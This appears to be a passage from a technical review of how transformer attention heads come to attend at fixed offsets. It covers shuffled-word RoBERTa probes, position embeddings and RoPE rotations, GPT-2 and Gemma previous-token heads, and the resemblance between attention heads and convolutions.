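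Sinha and colleagues had already found that the shuffled-word model did worse than the natural-text model when probed for grammatical relations, and Ravishankar and colleagues broke this result down by the distance between the related words. The gap between the two models was smallest for adjacent words. For the no-position model, the difficulty rose almost steadily with distance. The researchers attribute the shuffled-word model's strength at distance 1 to its preference for adjacent tokens. However, a probe that can recover positions could also do well there by predicting that neighbours are related, even if no head attends to them.

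The shuffled-word model does poorly on grammar tests that don't use an extra classifier. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models could pick the correct singular or plural form of a verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The natural-text model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled-word model 59%, where guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore contain a good deal of information about position without having learned what word order means in English.

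Fine-tuning makes up for this only on some tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues tested the models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, where the model must decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. On two of the SuperGLUE tasks, the shuffled-word model was only 1.75 points behind the natural-text model on average. On WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50%, the shuffled-word model scored 55.7%, compared with 62.9% for the natural-text model and 52.7% for the no-position model. On ReCoRD, a reading test, the shuffled-word model scored 61.1, the natural-text model 73.5 and the no-position model 23.8. What the shuffled-word model learned about neighbours was a poor substitute for natural word order on WinoGrande and ReCoRD, but on ReCoRD it was much better than having no positions at all.

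### How much the plot can support

The offset plot alone is modest evidence. Ravishankar and colleagues compare the lines by eye, run no significance test, and give no percentages in the text. Pooling the heads of a layer is a bigger problem than the small number of sentences, because the full-scale plots cannot show whether any single head is positional.

The two full-scale models also differ in both position embeddings and training text. The shuffled-word model has position embeddings and was trained on shuffled text, while the no-position model lacks them and was trained on natural text. The plot can show that the shuffled-word model uses position, but not which property of the shuffled text led it to do so. The small models test the word-piece explanation more cleanly, because both have position embeddings and they differ mainly in when the text was shuffled, but they are far smaller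 than RoBERTa and had very little training. The discussion of the plot also does not mention the natural-text model, so it is unclear whether shuffling weakens the preference for neighbours or leaves it intact.

Word pieces could even produce the peak directly. If the shuffled-word model attends from "watch" to "bird" and "ing" but has no preference among whole words, the plot will still peak at the adjacent offsets. Counting the pieces of split words separately from whole words would distinguish the two explanations. A peak among whole words would mean that the model had learned to attend to adjacent tokens even where they were hardly ever informative in training. If the peak appeared only among pieces, it would mean that the heads link parts of the same word, perhaps partly by using position.

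### Later evidence

Later studies used other measures, and the results of one conflict sharply with those of the 2022 probes. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tried to recover grammatical trees from the same shuffled-word RoBERTa. They trained a linear map to place related words close together, then joined the nearest words into a tree. This recovered 81.5% of the links between words for BERT, but at most 9.3% in any layer of the shuffled-word model, where the result was nearly the same for close and distant words. Fixed expressions such as "up to", whose words are adjacent, were among the worst, although a model that represented adjacent relations especially well should have done best on them.

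The figure of 9.3% is about what guessing would give, since a random tree over a 22-word sentence contains any particular link with probability 2/22, or 9.1%. Joining each word to the next would find every link between adjacent words, so a probe that recovered even approximate positions should beat chance. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the R² of 0.60 for position. It also conflicts with Sinha and colleagues' own results on the same collection of newspaper text, where a linear probe found 57% of the links and a more flexible one found 79%. Differences between the probes may explain part of the gap, but a result at chance level in every layer could also come from a technical fault. Running both kinds of probe on the same vectors would help to identify the cause.

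Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, examined attention in GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers. Some models were trained on text in normal order, some on reversed text, and some on text whose tokens had been rearranged across the whole input by one fixed permutation. The researchers ranked each attending token's attention weights from smallest to largest and averaged the ranks at each distance, so their measure uses every weight, not only the largest.

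The models trained on normal and reversed text favoured both adjacent tokens and the most distant ones, which in a causal model are the first tokens of the input. In the model trained on rearranged text, the preference generally declined with distance in most layers, and attention was more spread out, especially in the early and middle layers. Some preference for nearer tokens can therefore survive when word pieces no longer stay together. Because the measure averages over heads, it does not show whether any single head favours the previous token. A fixed permutation also moves each position's original neighbour to the same new place every time. A head could learn all of these places and attend entirely by position, but its offsets would be scattered, so neither an average by distance nor a maximum-offset plot would reveal this.

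A permutation test can detect both kinds of positional head. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) scores each head by comparing its attention before and after the input tokens are rearranged. A head is positional if its attention weights stay at the same positions and symbolic if they move with the tokens. Every head in a bidirectional model without position embeddings must be symbolic by this definition, so the correct result for the control is known in advance. Running the test on each head of the shuffled-word RoBERTa would show whether the attention to neighbours depends on which tokens they are. A head that spreads its attention evenly meets both definitions, so the test also needs an offset count to show whether the head prefers any position.

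## How a head comes to attend at a fixed offset

A head attends at a fixed offset when its scores depend on the positions of tokens and hardly at all on their identity. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so positional information has to enter through one or both of them. It can come from added position vectors, from rotations of the queries and keys, or from the causal mask alone. The resulting heads look alike in an offset count, but they work differently and fail on different texts.

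### Position embeddings and the parts of a score

In the first layer of a model with position embeddings, each token enters as a sum of two vectors: eᵢ for what the token is and pᵢ for where it stands. Let M be the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and leave out the division by √d for now. The score then splits into four parts:

```
sᵢⱼ = eᵢ M eⱼᵀ    token–token
    + eᵢ M pⱼᵀ    token–position
    + pᵢ M eⱼᵀ    position–token
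    + pᵢ M pⱼᵀ    position–position
```

Only the position–position part is the same in every text. If it outweighs the others and is largest at j = i − 1 for every i, the result is a previous-token head.

To attend at a fixed offset, a head needs position vectors with a regular structure, such as waves. GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, but its heads have only 64 components, so M can't store 1,024 unrelated pairs of positions. Suppose two components of pᵢ are cos(ωi) and sin(ωi). The dot product of this pair with the same pair in pⱼ is cos(ω(j − i)), which depends only on the offset. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes this property for sinusoidal position embeddings. The cosine is largest at offset 0 and equal at −1 and +1, so it doesn't distinguish the previous token from the next one. But if M rotates the query's pair back by the same angle ω at every position, the product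 becomes cos(ω(j − i + 1)), which peaks at offset −1.

A two-layer attention-only model that comes with TransformerLens has a head of this kind, L0H3. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a web page about the model, compares three runs on random tokens. With position embeddings only, the head's scores peak at −1, and softmax puts practically all the weight there. With token embeddings only, the scores are flat on average except at the start marker, which gets all the weight. With both, the head divides its attention mainly between the previous token and the start marker, and offsets 0 and −2 get about 0.07 each.

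A second head in the same layer attends most to offset −2. Computed from position alone, its attention weights are about 0.59 at that offset, 0.28 at −1 and 0.10 at −3. Adding the token embeddings spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens. In both heads, the position vectors determine which offset gets the most attention, and the token embeddings spread some of that attention to nearby offsets.

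### The first layer of GPT-2

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the first-layer scores of the smallest GPT-2 in this way, using only the model's weights. GPT-2 complicates the formula in two ways. Before the attention step, it divides each sum eᵢ + pᵢ by the standard deviation σᵢ of its components. It also adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and every key. The key bias raises all the scores in a row equally, so softmax cancels it, but the query bias leaves two extra parts. With b for the query bias multiplied by W_Kᵀ, the score is:

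```
sᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) M (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)  +  b eⱼᵀ / σⱼ  +  b pⱼᵀ / σⱼ
```

The first term contains the four parts above, which makes six in all. (Kamoda and colleagues fold the remaining steps of the rescaling into M and b.)

Two of the six parts depend on position without involving either token's embedding, apart from the division by σ. The last one, b pⱼᵀ / σⱼ, rises almost linearly with j, so later positions score higher whichever token is attending. Because the mask hides everything after the attending token, the highest remaining scores are at the nearest positions. The position–position part oscillates along the text and is also high near the attending token. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two parts and applied softmax, the weight was concentrated on the last few tokens and the oscillations almost disappeared.

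These two parts explain a preference for nearby tokens better than a preference for the previous token. A score that rises with j is highest at the attending token itself, so in a previous-token head something else must push the score at offset 0 below the score at offset −1.

Kamoda and colleagues compared their prediction with the average attention from position 500 in ordinary web text. Head L0H7 followed the predicted curve closely, but L0H1 did not. The researchers attribute the mismatch to L0H1's token–token part. That part is highest when the two tokens are identical and ranges from −47 to 127, while the head's position–position part spans only about 40.

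Even L0H7 responds to which tokens are present as well as to their positions. For the word piece "iens", its highest token–token score among 50,257 tokens is for " sap", the first half of "sapiens". Over the whole vocabulary, its token–token scores were the best of the 12 heads at picking out pairs that often occur together, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The head therefore attends more to nearby tokens in general and also to tokens that complete a word or name, but an average over many texts shows only the effect of distance.

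### Rotations as a sum of cosines

With RoPE, the score adds up the results for all the rotated pairs of query and key components. Take pair m, which turns by θₘ radians per token. Let Aₘ be the length of the query pair times the length of the key pair, and φₘ the angle from the query pair to the key pair before rotation. Rotation adds iθₘ to the query's angle and jθₘ to the key's, so the angle between them becomes φₘ + (j − i)θₘ. A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. With k for the offset j − i, the score is therefore:

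```
s(k) = Σₘ Aₘ cos(θₘ k + φₘ)
```

In general, Aₘ and φₘ vary with the two tokens. But if all tokens have nearly the same query and nearly the same key, Aₘ and φₘ are nearly constant, and the score depends almost entirely on the offset. The angles φₘ then determine where the score peaks. If φₘ = θₘ, each term becomes Aₘ cos(θₘ(k + 1)), and all the cosines equal 1 at offset −1.

Here is the calculation for two pairs with Aₘ = 1, one turning by 1 radian per token and the other by 0.5:

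| Offset | Pair at 1 radian | Pair at 0.5 radians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| −4 | −0.99 | 0.07 | −0.92 |
| −7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 |
| −14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.88 |

The fast pair alone would give offsets −1 and −7 nearly the same score, because six tokens rotate it almost a full turn of 6.28 radians. At −7 the slower pair is about half a turn from its peak, so it cancels the fast pair's false peak. The fast pair provides most of the separation between the previous token and its immediate neighbours. But the two pairs together also repeat, and at offset −14 their total is back to 1.88.

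The effect of a repeat depends on the lengths of the vectors and of the text. If both amplitudes are 10 instead of 1, a token with ten others before it gives the previous token a weight of about 0.99. A token with 20 others before it gives the previous token only about 0.68, because offsets −13 and −14 receive 0.10 and 0.21.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a proof in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*. They give every token the same query vector and set every key to that vector rotated forward by one step. The score at offset −1 is then the vector's squared length. Every other offset scores lower, because no whole number of 1-radian steps makes an exact number of full turns. A longer vector widens the gap, so for any fixed text length, the attention weight at −1 can be made as close to 1 as we like. Setting queries and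 keys equal puts the peak at offset 0, and rotating the keys by more steps puts it further back.

The same work shows that RoPE does not automatically make attention fade with distance, contrary to a common belief. If the components of queries and keys are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected score is 0 at every offset. RoPE makes a positional head possible, but training has to line up the queries and keys.

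### Repeats in longer texts

Barbero and colleagues' proof needs its limit on text length, because Du and colleagues prove that with constant queries and keys, infinitely many offsets have scores within any chosen margin of the maximum, whatever the frequencies. By itself, this theorem matters little in practice, since the near-maximum scores in its proof may recur only at offsets far longer than any real text. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and also prove a stronger version, which accounts for heads that rely on only a few pairs and allows queries and keys to vary.

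Repeats occur at practical lengths. In Qwen3-8B, head L0H20 attends mainly to the previous token, but a considerable share of its attention goes to fainter lines further back. Du and colleagues changed the score so that each pair counts only within its first full turn. In the example above, the pair at 1 radian would count up to six tokens back and the pair at 0.5 radians up to 12, so nothing would remain at −14. The change removed the faint lines in L0H20, which is good evidence that repetition had caused them.

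Some of the distant lines that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B may have the same origin. Qwen's L6H2, for example, has a strong line at −1 and faint ones more than 2,000 tokens back, as we would expect from repetition, but Du and colleagues did not test that head.

Repeats also drew attention away from nearby tokens in small GPT-2-style models with RoPE, trained on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous four, modulo 1,000. When the sequences grew from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers, the ordinary model kept 76.7% of its attention to nearby tokens, while a model trained with the one-turn limit kept 82.8%.

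Removing the repeats from an existing model usually improved its performance on long texts. Du and colleagues tested five models on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, and scores rose for four of them, including from 35.7 to 40.0 for Qwen3-8B. The score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2, so that model seems to have come to rely on the later turns.

### What Gemma 7B learned

Barbero and colleagues looked for their construction in Gemma 7B. Each of its heads splits queries and keys into 128 pairs of dimensions, which rotate at between 1 and about 0.0001 radians per token. They measured the average length of each query and key pair on ten quotations from Shakespeare. A pair of near-zero length can hardly affect the attention score, so the lengths show which frequencies a head can use. The slowest pairs had most of the length, and the fastest ones mattered mainly in the first and last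 layers.

Two of the 16 heads in the first layer had unusually long vectors at the highest frequencies. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. Barbero and colleagues number these heads from 1, so head 8 is probably L0H7, the strongest previous-token head that Cheng and colleagues found in Gemma.

If the model follows the construction, the rotated query and key should point in almost the same direction at the preferred offset, and the score should approach its upper limit, the product of their lengths divided by √d. In head 5, the scores at offset 0 reached between 70% and 81% of the limit for six tokens of one example. The match is looser for head 8:

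| Token | Upper limit | Score at −1 | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 31.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 35.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 102.4 | 18.9 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 57.2 | 13.7 | 3.1 |

The scores at −1 are only 18% to 45% of the limit. Barbero and colleagues expect a larger gap here because the head has to learn a separate rotation for every pair, but these figures alone hardly justify calling the two constructions "strikingly similar". The head still works well because softmax depends on differences between scores. Even for token 7, the score at −1 is 10.6 higher than at offset 0, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one.

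Gemma also has a head that uses position and content together. It attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Fast pairs help it pick out the preceding position. One slow pair separates the start marker from all other tokens, adding about 25 to the undivided score when the attended token is the start marker and subtracting about 85 otherwise. This pair turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or only a quarter of a circle over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens, so it works almost regardless of distance. Although the head uses position precisely, few of its targets in ordinary text would be at −1.

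Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, the partial rotation used in Gemma 4, to keep such slow pairs reliable in very long texts. It leaves the slowest pairs unrotated and still rotates the fast ones that positional heads need. In 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on Wikipedia, rotating only the fastest 75% of the pairs gave a perplexity of 4.44, compared with 4.46 for full RoPE and 4.86 for no rotation.

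*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* links moderately high frequencies to positional behaviour in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3, and the very highest to nearly uniform attention. The apparent disagreement over the fastest frequencies probably comes from the measurement. The study divides the text into blocks, averages the attention within each, and swaps blocks to see whether the attention moves with them. A pair at 1 radian per token completes a turn about every six tokens, so averaging over a block flattens its wave. The test can therefore detect a preference for a region of the text but would blur a preference for an adjacent token.

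### Why the content drops out

If queries and keys barely vary between tokens, the cosine formula depends only on the offset. Cheng and colleagues tested this condition in Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the heads whose average weight reaches 0.1 at an offset from 0 to −4.

In the earlier test on random tokens, most of these heads kept at least half of their average weight at the preferred offset, and in many that weight increased, so grammar and meaning can't be the main source of the pattern.

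The researchers then stacked the queries of all tokens, before rotation, into one matrix and did the same with the keys. If every token had the same query up to a scale factor, the matrix would have rank one. To measure how close a matrix comes, they used its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give its extent along a set of perpendicular directions:

```
r₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )
```

An r₁ of 1 means that all the vectors lie along a single line. In each model, the average r₁ for the selected heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and was lower for heads in general. The vectors' lengths also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

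Even at an r₁ of 0.9, content can still affect the scores somewhat, because the part of a typical vector that lies off the main line is about a third as long as the part along it. If only the keys are constant, the identity of the attended token has no effect, but the offset with the highest score may depend on the attending token. If only the queries are constant, the identity of the attended token can still raise or lower its score. The pure cosine sum requires both to be nearly constant, so it is an approximation for many of these heads.

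The queries and keys are nearly constant across tokens because of how W_Q and W_K combine with the vectors that enter the layer. The weight matrices themselves are not simple, since they and the incoming vectors all have much higher rank than the queries and keys. Cheng and colleagues could explain the near-constancy for the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with one central axis. The selected heads' matrices strongly amplify the component along that axis, which nearly all tokens share, so the differences between tokens become relatively small. The effect is clear in Gemma and moderate in Llama.

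In Qwen2.5, biases produce the same result. The model adds a constant vector to every query and key, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that this vector is large enough to outweigh the part that depends on the token. (One sentence in their paper describes the bias as the smaller of the two, but their conclusion requires it to be the larger.) Neither explanation covers deeper layers, where earlier attention has already changed the vectors. Most of the strongest previous-token heads the study lists are in those layers, so it remains an open question why their queries and keys vary so little.

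To find out which frequencies matter, the researchers divided a head's 64 pairs into three bands. They then left six pairs unrotated in one band at a time and recalculated the average weight at the head's preferred offset. The weight fell in all three models when the unrotated pairs were fast, fell mildly when they were medium, and changed least when they were slow.

Leaving a pair unrotated replaces its cosine with a constant, so the pair no longer affects the differences between offsets. In the two-pair example, removing the rotation at 1 radian cuts the previous token's lead over its neighbours from 0.58 to 0.12. Removing the rotation at 0.5 radians leaves a lead of 0.46, but the false peak at −7 returns. The cosine of a pair at 0.0001 radians changes by less than a hundred-millionth from one token to the next, so that pair can't help a head choose between neighbours.

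### A proof for a simplified model

Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can produce a previous-token head, though in a far simpler network than the ones they measured. Their model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward steps. It receives a list of inputs, each followed by its label, and must predict the label of a final input that has appeared before. The first layer can help by passing each input to the label one position later, so training on this task favors attention at an offset of −1.

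The proof assumes that all token embeddings share a common component, as they would on a cone, that the frequencies acting on this component add up to a single sharp peak, and that the content uses only slow frequencies. It also fixes the key matrices and restricts the first layer's queries to the common component. Under these conditions, gradient descent brings the attention weight at offset −1 to at least 1 − ε, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a text of N tokens.

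The theorem therefore shows that near-constant queries and keys, with suitable frequencies, are enough for such a head to emerge in this model. The model's design largely determines this outcome, because the first layer can learn only from position, not content. Measurements on finished models don't show how large models come to have near-constant queries and keys during training.

### Heads without a position signal

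If a model adds no position vectors and makes no rotations, a single head cannot produce the pattern. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a text of three tokens, a start marker followed by the same token twice. The second and third tokens have identical vectors and so identical keys. The third token must give them equal scores, and its weights are:

```
a₃₂ = a₃₃ = exp(s₃₃) / ( exp(s₃₁) + 2 exp(s₃₃) ) < 1/2
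```

Neither a₃₂ nor a₃₃ can be close to 1, so a head cannot reliably attend to the previous token or to the current one.

Adjacent repeats are rare in ordinary text, but the head also fails without them. In the first layer, "sat" has the same query in "the cat sat" and "cat the sat", and "the" and "cat" have the same keys. If "sat" gives "cat" a weight of 0.9 in the first text, it must do so in the second, where the previous token is "the". The head can't detect the order of the earlier tokens, and a repeated token is a convenient way to show this within one text.

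Barbero and colleagues prove their claim only for "a head operating in isolation", and their example fits the first layer, where two copies of a token enter the head as identical vectors. After one layer of causal attention, the copies can differ, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start marker a weight of 1/2 at the second token and 1/3 at the third.

The start marker is essential in this example. If the text were only one repeated token, every average of value vectors would be the same, so all positions would keep identical vectors through every layer and no head could find the previous token. With varied tokens or a start marker, the mask lets the vectors carry some information about order. Haviv and colleagues suggest that models use the mask to estimate how many tokens come before the current one.

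Zuo and colleagues propose a source of relative position information. In causal models without a position signal, they observed that the vectors of nearby tokens are more similar than those of distant ones, and that this pattern can occur even before training. It could arise from averaging. Suppose each token's vector is the plain average of all value vectors up to and including its position, and that the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine similarity between the tokens' vectors at positions m and n, with m smaller than n, is then √(m/n). For position 10, it is 0.95 with position 9 and 0.71 with position 5.

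A head that favours similar vectors would therefore favour nearby tokens, but the signal weakens later in the text. At position 100, the similarity is 0.995 with position 99 and 0.990 with position 98. The current token also has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the head again needs a way to rule out offset 0.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

GPT-2 appears to use such traces even though it has position embeddings. Its clearest previous-token head is L4H11. Averaging the position embeddings within each group of ten consecutive positions barely changes the head's attention pattern, although neighbours in a group then share the same position embedding. But if every fifth token cannot attend to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, L4H11 attends less reliably to the previous token at those places, even with the original position embeddings intact.

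The likely explanation involves several layers. Some early heads spread their attention widely over the preceding tokens and so leave information about position in each token's vector. Heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 use this information to give later tokens higher scores. The mask removes all tokens after the current one, and the heads give low scores to tokens that resemble the current one, including the current token itself. This rules out offset 0, so the previous token gets the highest score. L3H3 gives that token about twice as much attention as all others combined.

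L4H11 is much more precise because it seems to combine the results of these earlier heads. The scores before softmax dip at offset 0 in L2H2 but peak at −1 in L4H11. Averaging the position information within groups of ten just before each head badly damages L2H2 but does little damage to L4H11. By layer 4, tokens probably carry information about which token came before them, so the head no longer has to compute this from position.

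This mechanism is consistent with the proof by Barbero and colleagues, which concerns a head whose input contains no information about token order. L4H11 receives vectors that four layers have already changed. The same applies to the global layers of Muse Glimmer, where a previous-token head would depend on the local layers before it.

Repeated tokens cause problems in both the proof and GPT-2, for related reasons. In the proof, two identical neighbours have identical keys and must receive equal weights. In GPT-2, the early heads attend little to tokens that resemble the current one, including the previous token when it is a copy. L4H11 then attends to that previous token less reliably. A RoPE head with constant queries and keys should not have this problem, because it rotates the keys of the two copies by different angles.

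Text with many doubled tokens could therefore help show which mechanism a head uses. Random tokens are unsuitable because, with a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt of 6,000 random tokens has only about a 6% chance of containing an adjacent repeat.

### Scoring the capacity for position from the weights

All these tests except Kamoda and colleagues' decomposition require running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a score for RoPE heads that needs no text. Let R(Δ) be the rotation for a distance of Δ tokens, and L the length of text the model can handle. The score ρ measures how much the rotation changes the matrix that links queries to keys:

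```
G(Δ) = W_Q R(Δ) W_Kᵀ

ρ = average of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²   over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, … up to L
```

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each distance is double the previous one because RoPE's frequencies are also spaced by a constant factor, so the sample covers both fast and slow pairs. Multiplying W_Q or W_K by a constant does not change ρ.

For a head with a single pair and W_Q = W_K = the identity matrix, each ratio is 2(1 − cos θΔ). With L = 8, ρ is about 2.3 for a pair that turns 1 radian per token and almost 0 for a pair that turns 0.0001 radians per token. A high ρ thus means that a large share of the head's weight is on pairs that turn noticeably within the length of the text.

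Bento compared ρ with the strength of induction heads, which find their target by matching tokens and so should depend little on distance. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1:

| Model | Correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
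| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The relationship holds in all four models but is looser in the two larger ones, and it was tested only at the low end of the scale. Bento does not report a correlation with previous-token scores, so it is still unknown whether the heads with the highest ρ attend at fixed offsets.

In a second experiment, Bento used ρ to choose which heads to adapt to longer texts with YaRN, a method that slows RoPE's rotations. Applying YaRN to every head raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. Changing fewer heads should do less damage however they are chosen, so without a comparison with a random half, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using ρ.

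Bento stresses that ρ measures capacity rather than use. If ρ is 0, the head's scores are the same at all the sampled distances, whatever the text. A high ρ does not guarantee that the scores vary much with distance, because the vectors that reach the head may hardly use the components that rotate quickly. Cheng and colleagues' findings also show that a positional head depends on how the weights combine with the token vectors, and ρ includes only the weights. Because ρ leaves out biases, Bento tested only models without them. ρ would therefore miss the mechanism that Cheng and colleagues found in the first layer of Qwen2.5.

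ρ also does not show which offset a head attends to most. In the single-pair example, rotating the keys by one step moves the peak from 0 to −1, and rotating them by five steps moves it to −5, but ρ stays the same.

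## How far local heads resemble convolutions

A convolution computes the output at each position from a small window of neighbours, using the same weights at every position. A head that always attends to the previous token performs part of this computation. An idealised set of heads can reproduce a convolution exactly, but heads in trained language models resemble one only in some respects.

### A convolution as a sum of heads

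Suppose each position holds a single number, and the weights are −1 for the previous position, 2 for the current one and −1 for the next. In the sequence 2, 5, 3, the output at the middle position is −2 + 10 − 3 = 5. The convolution then moves one place along and applies the same three weights again. In a neural network each position holds a vector, so each weight becomes a matrix. Leaving out the constant that networks usually add, a convolution of width 3 is:

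```
yᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ C₋₁ + xᵢ C₀ + xᵢ₊₁ C₊₁
```

The three matrices differ from one another, but they do not depend on i or on the tokens.

A head that puts all its weight on one offset produces one term of this sum. Its output is the value vector of a single token, which the model multiplies by the head's output matrix W_O. Three such heads, numbered 1 to 3, contribute:

```
head at −1:   xᵢ₋₁ W_V⁽¹⁾ W_O⁽¹⁾
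head at  0:   xᵢ   W_V⁽²⁾ W_O⁽²⁾
head at +1:   xᵢ₊₁ W_V⁽³⁾ W_O⁽³⁾
```

The layer adds the three results, which gives the convolution above, with C₋₁ = W_V⁽¹⁾ W_O⁽¹⁾ and so on. Heads in a causal model can't attend to offset +1, but heads at −2, −1 and 0 give a convolution of width 3 that uses no later tokens. The match fails at the edges of the text. A convolution usually fills in zeros for a missing neighbour, but a head's weights must sum to 1, so at the first token a head with offset −1 must put its weight elsewhere.

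A single head can also divide its weight among several offsets in fixed proportions, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This resembles a lightweight convolution, which has a single number for each offset instead of a matrix. *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) describes self-attention in general as a lightweight convolution whose weights change with the input.

### The theorem for images

A filter covering K by K pixels of an image has K² offsets, each with its own matrix. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that an attention layer with K² heads can reproduce any such filter under two conditions. The attention scores must include a relative position encoding, a vector that depends only on the offset between two pixels and has at least three components. The filter also cannot have more output components than either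 a head's value vector or the layer's output.

The proof constructs the heads. Here is the version for text, where k is the offset and Δ the offset we want a head to attend to:

```
s(k) = −α (k − Δ)² = −α k² + 2αΔ k − αΔ²
```

The last term is the same for every attended token, so softmax cancels it. The rest is the dot product of the position encoding (k², k) and a vector the head can learn, (−α, 2αΔ). The construction sets the content-dependent part of the score to zero. As α grows, all the weight moves to offset Δ. With Δ = −1 and α = 5, the previous token receives about 0.987 of the weight. Assigning one head to each offset completes the proof. For images, the position encoding needs three components, the squared distance and the two coordinates.

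Cordonnier and colleagues also showed that heads can reproduce a convolution even if each one spreads its attention over several positions, as long as their patterns are fixed and different enough to be combined. Suppose one head gives 0.6 to the previous token and 0.4 to the current one, and another does the reverse. Three times the first pattern minus twice the second is 1 for the previous token and 0 for the current one. The value and output matrices can supply the factors 3 and −2.

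Fewer heads are needed to reproduce a convolution if each token covers more of the image. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) considers models that cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. By its formula, nine heads can reproduce a filter up to 33 pixels wide if the patches are 16 pixels wide, because the filter then reaches no further than the adjacent patches.

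### What the image models learned

To see whether heads learn such patterns, Cordonnier and colleagues trained models of six layers with nine heads each, enough for a 3-by-3 filter in every layer. The task was CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes. They compared three kinds of attention with ResNet18, a standard convolutional network:

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
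| ResNet18 | 93.8% | 11.2 million |
| Attention, encoding from the proof | 93.8% | 12.1 million |
| Attention, learned encoding, position only | 91.8% | 12.3 million |
| Attention, learned encoding and content | 87.1% | 29.5 million |

With the encoding from the proof, the centres of the heads' attention formed a grid around the attending pixel. They stayed close to it in the first two layers, and many moved further away in the deeper layers. This is weaker evidence that heads resemble convolutions than it seems, because the encoding forces every head to attend to a round patch at some offset, and training can change only the patch's centre and width. The centres also started at random points near the attending pixel.

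The learned encodings are a better test because they start from random vectors and can take any shape. When the attention scores depended only on position, some heads in the first two layers, and a few in the third, still learned to attend to single pixels at fixed offsets. Others attended to broad symmetrical patterns or distant pixels. When the scores could also depend on content, some heads in layers 2 and 3 kept a constant offset, and others attended based on the image's content.

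The model did not need a complete filter for good accuracy, however. In a variant whose patches could be stretched, the researchers removed the 15 of 54 heads whose attention was extremely narrow or nearly uniform. This left five of the six layers with too few heads for the kind of 3-by-3 filter used in the proof, but after a little more training the accuracy returned to its previous value of 93.4%.

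Cordonnier and colleagues note that their theorem extends to text, where K heads can express a convolution of width K. They had not tested text models, so they claim only that such models can convolve a sequence, not that the models learn to do so.

### Three tests for a language model

A head in a language model behaves like part of a convolution if it meets three conditions:

1. Most of its weight falls on a few nearby offsets.
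2. The weights at those offsets are the same whatever the tokens are.
3. The weights are the same wherever the attending token stands in the text.

A maximum-offset plot only partly shows whether a head attends to nearby tokens, because it omits the size of the attention weights. It gives indirect evidence of whether the tokens themselves influence attention. If all of a head's targets lie at −1 in varied text, the tokens do not affect which offset gets the most attention, but they may still affect how much it gets. A head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.9 when it is a common word and 0.3 when it is a rare one can produce the same plot as a head that always gives it 0.9.

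The usual plot also pools all positions. If a head attended to the previous token in the first half of a text and to a sink in the second half, the plot would show half of its targets at −1. Separate plots for early and late tokens would show that the head's behavior changes with position.

### GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2's first layer is a good place to apply the tests, because each token's vector there is still the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. A web post from 2025, *positional kernels of attention heads*, uses this to separate the two influences on a head. Splitting the score into a positional part and a content part turns the attention weight into a product:

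```
aᵢⱼ = κᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σₘ κᵢₘ cᵢₘ
```

Here κ is the positional kernel, the attention the head would give if every token were the same, and c is the exponential of the content part. The split is approximate in GPT-2, which rescales each vector before the attention step, but the rescaling factor is nearly constant. The 12 heads fall into these groups:

| Heads in layer 0 | Reach of the positional kernel | Influence of the tokens |
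|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | about the last 5 tokens | strong |
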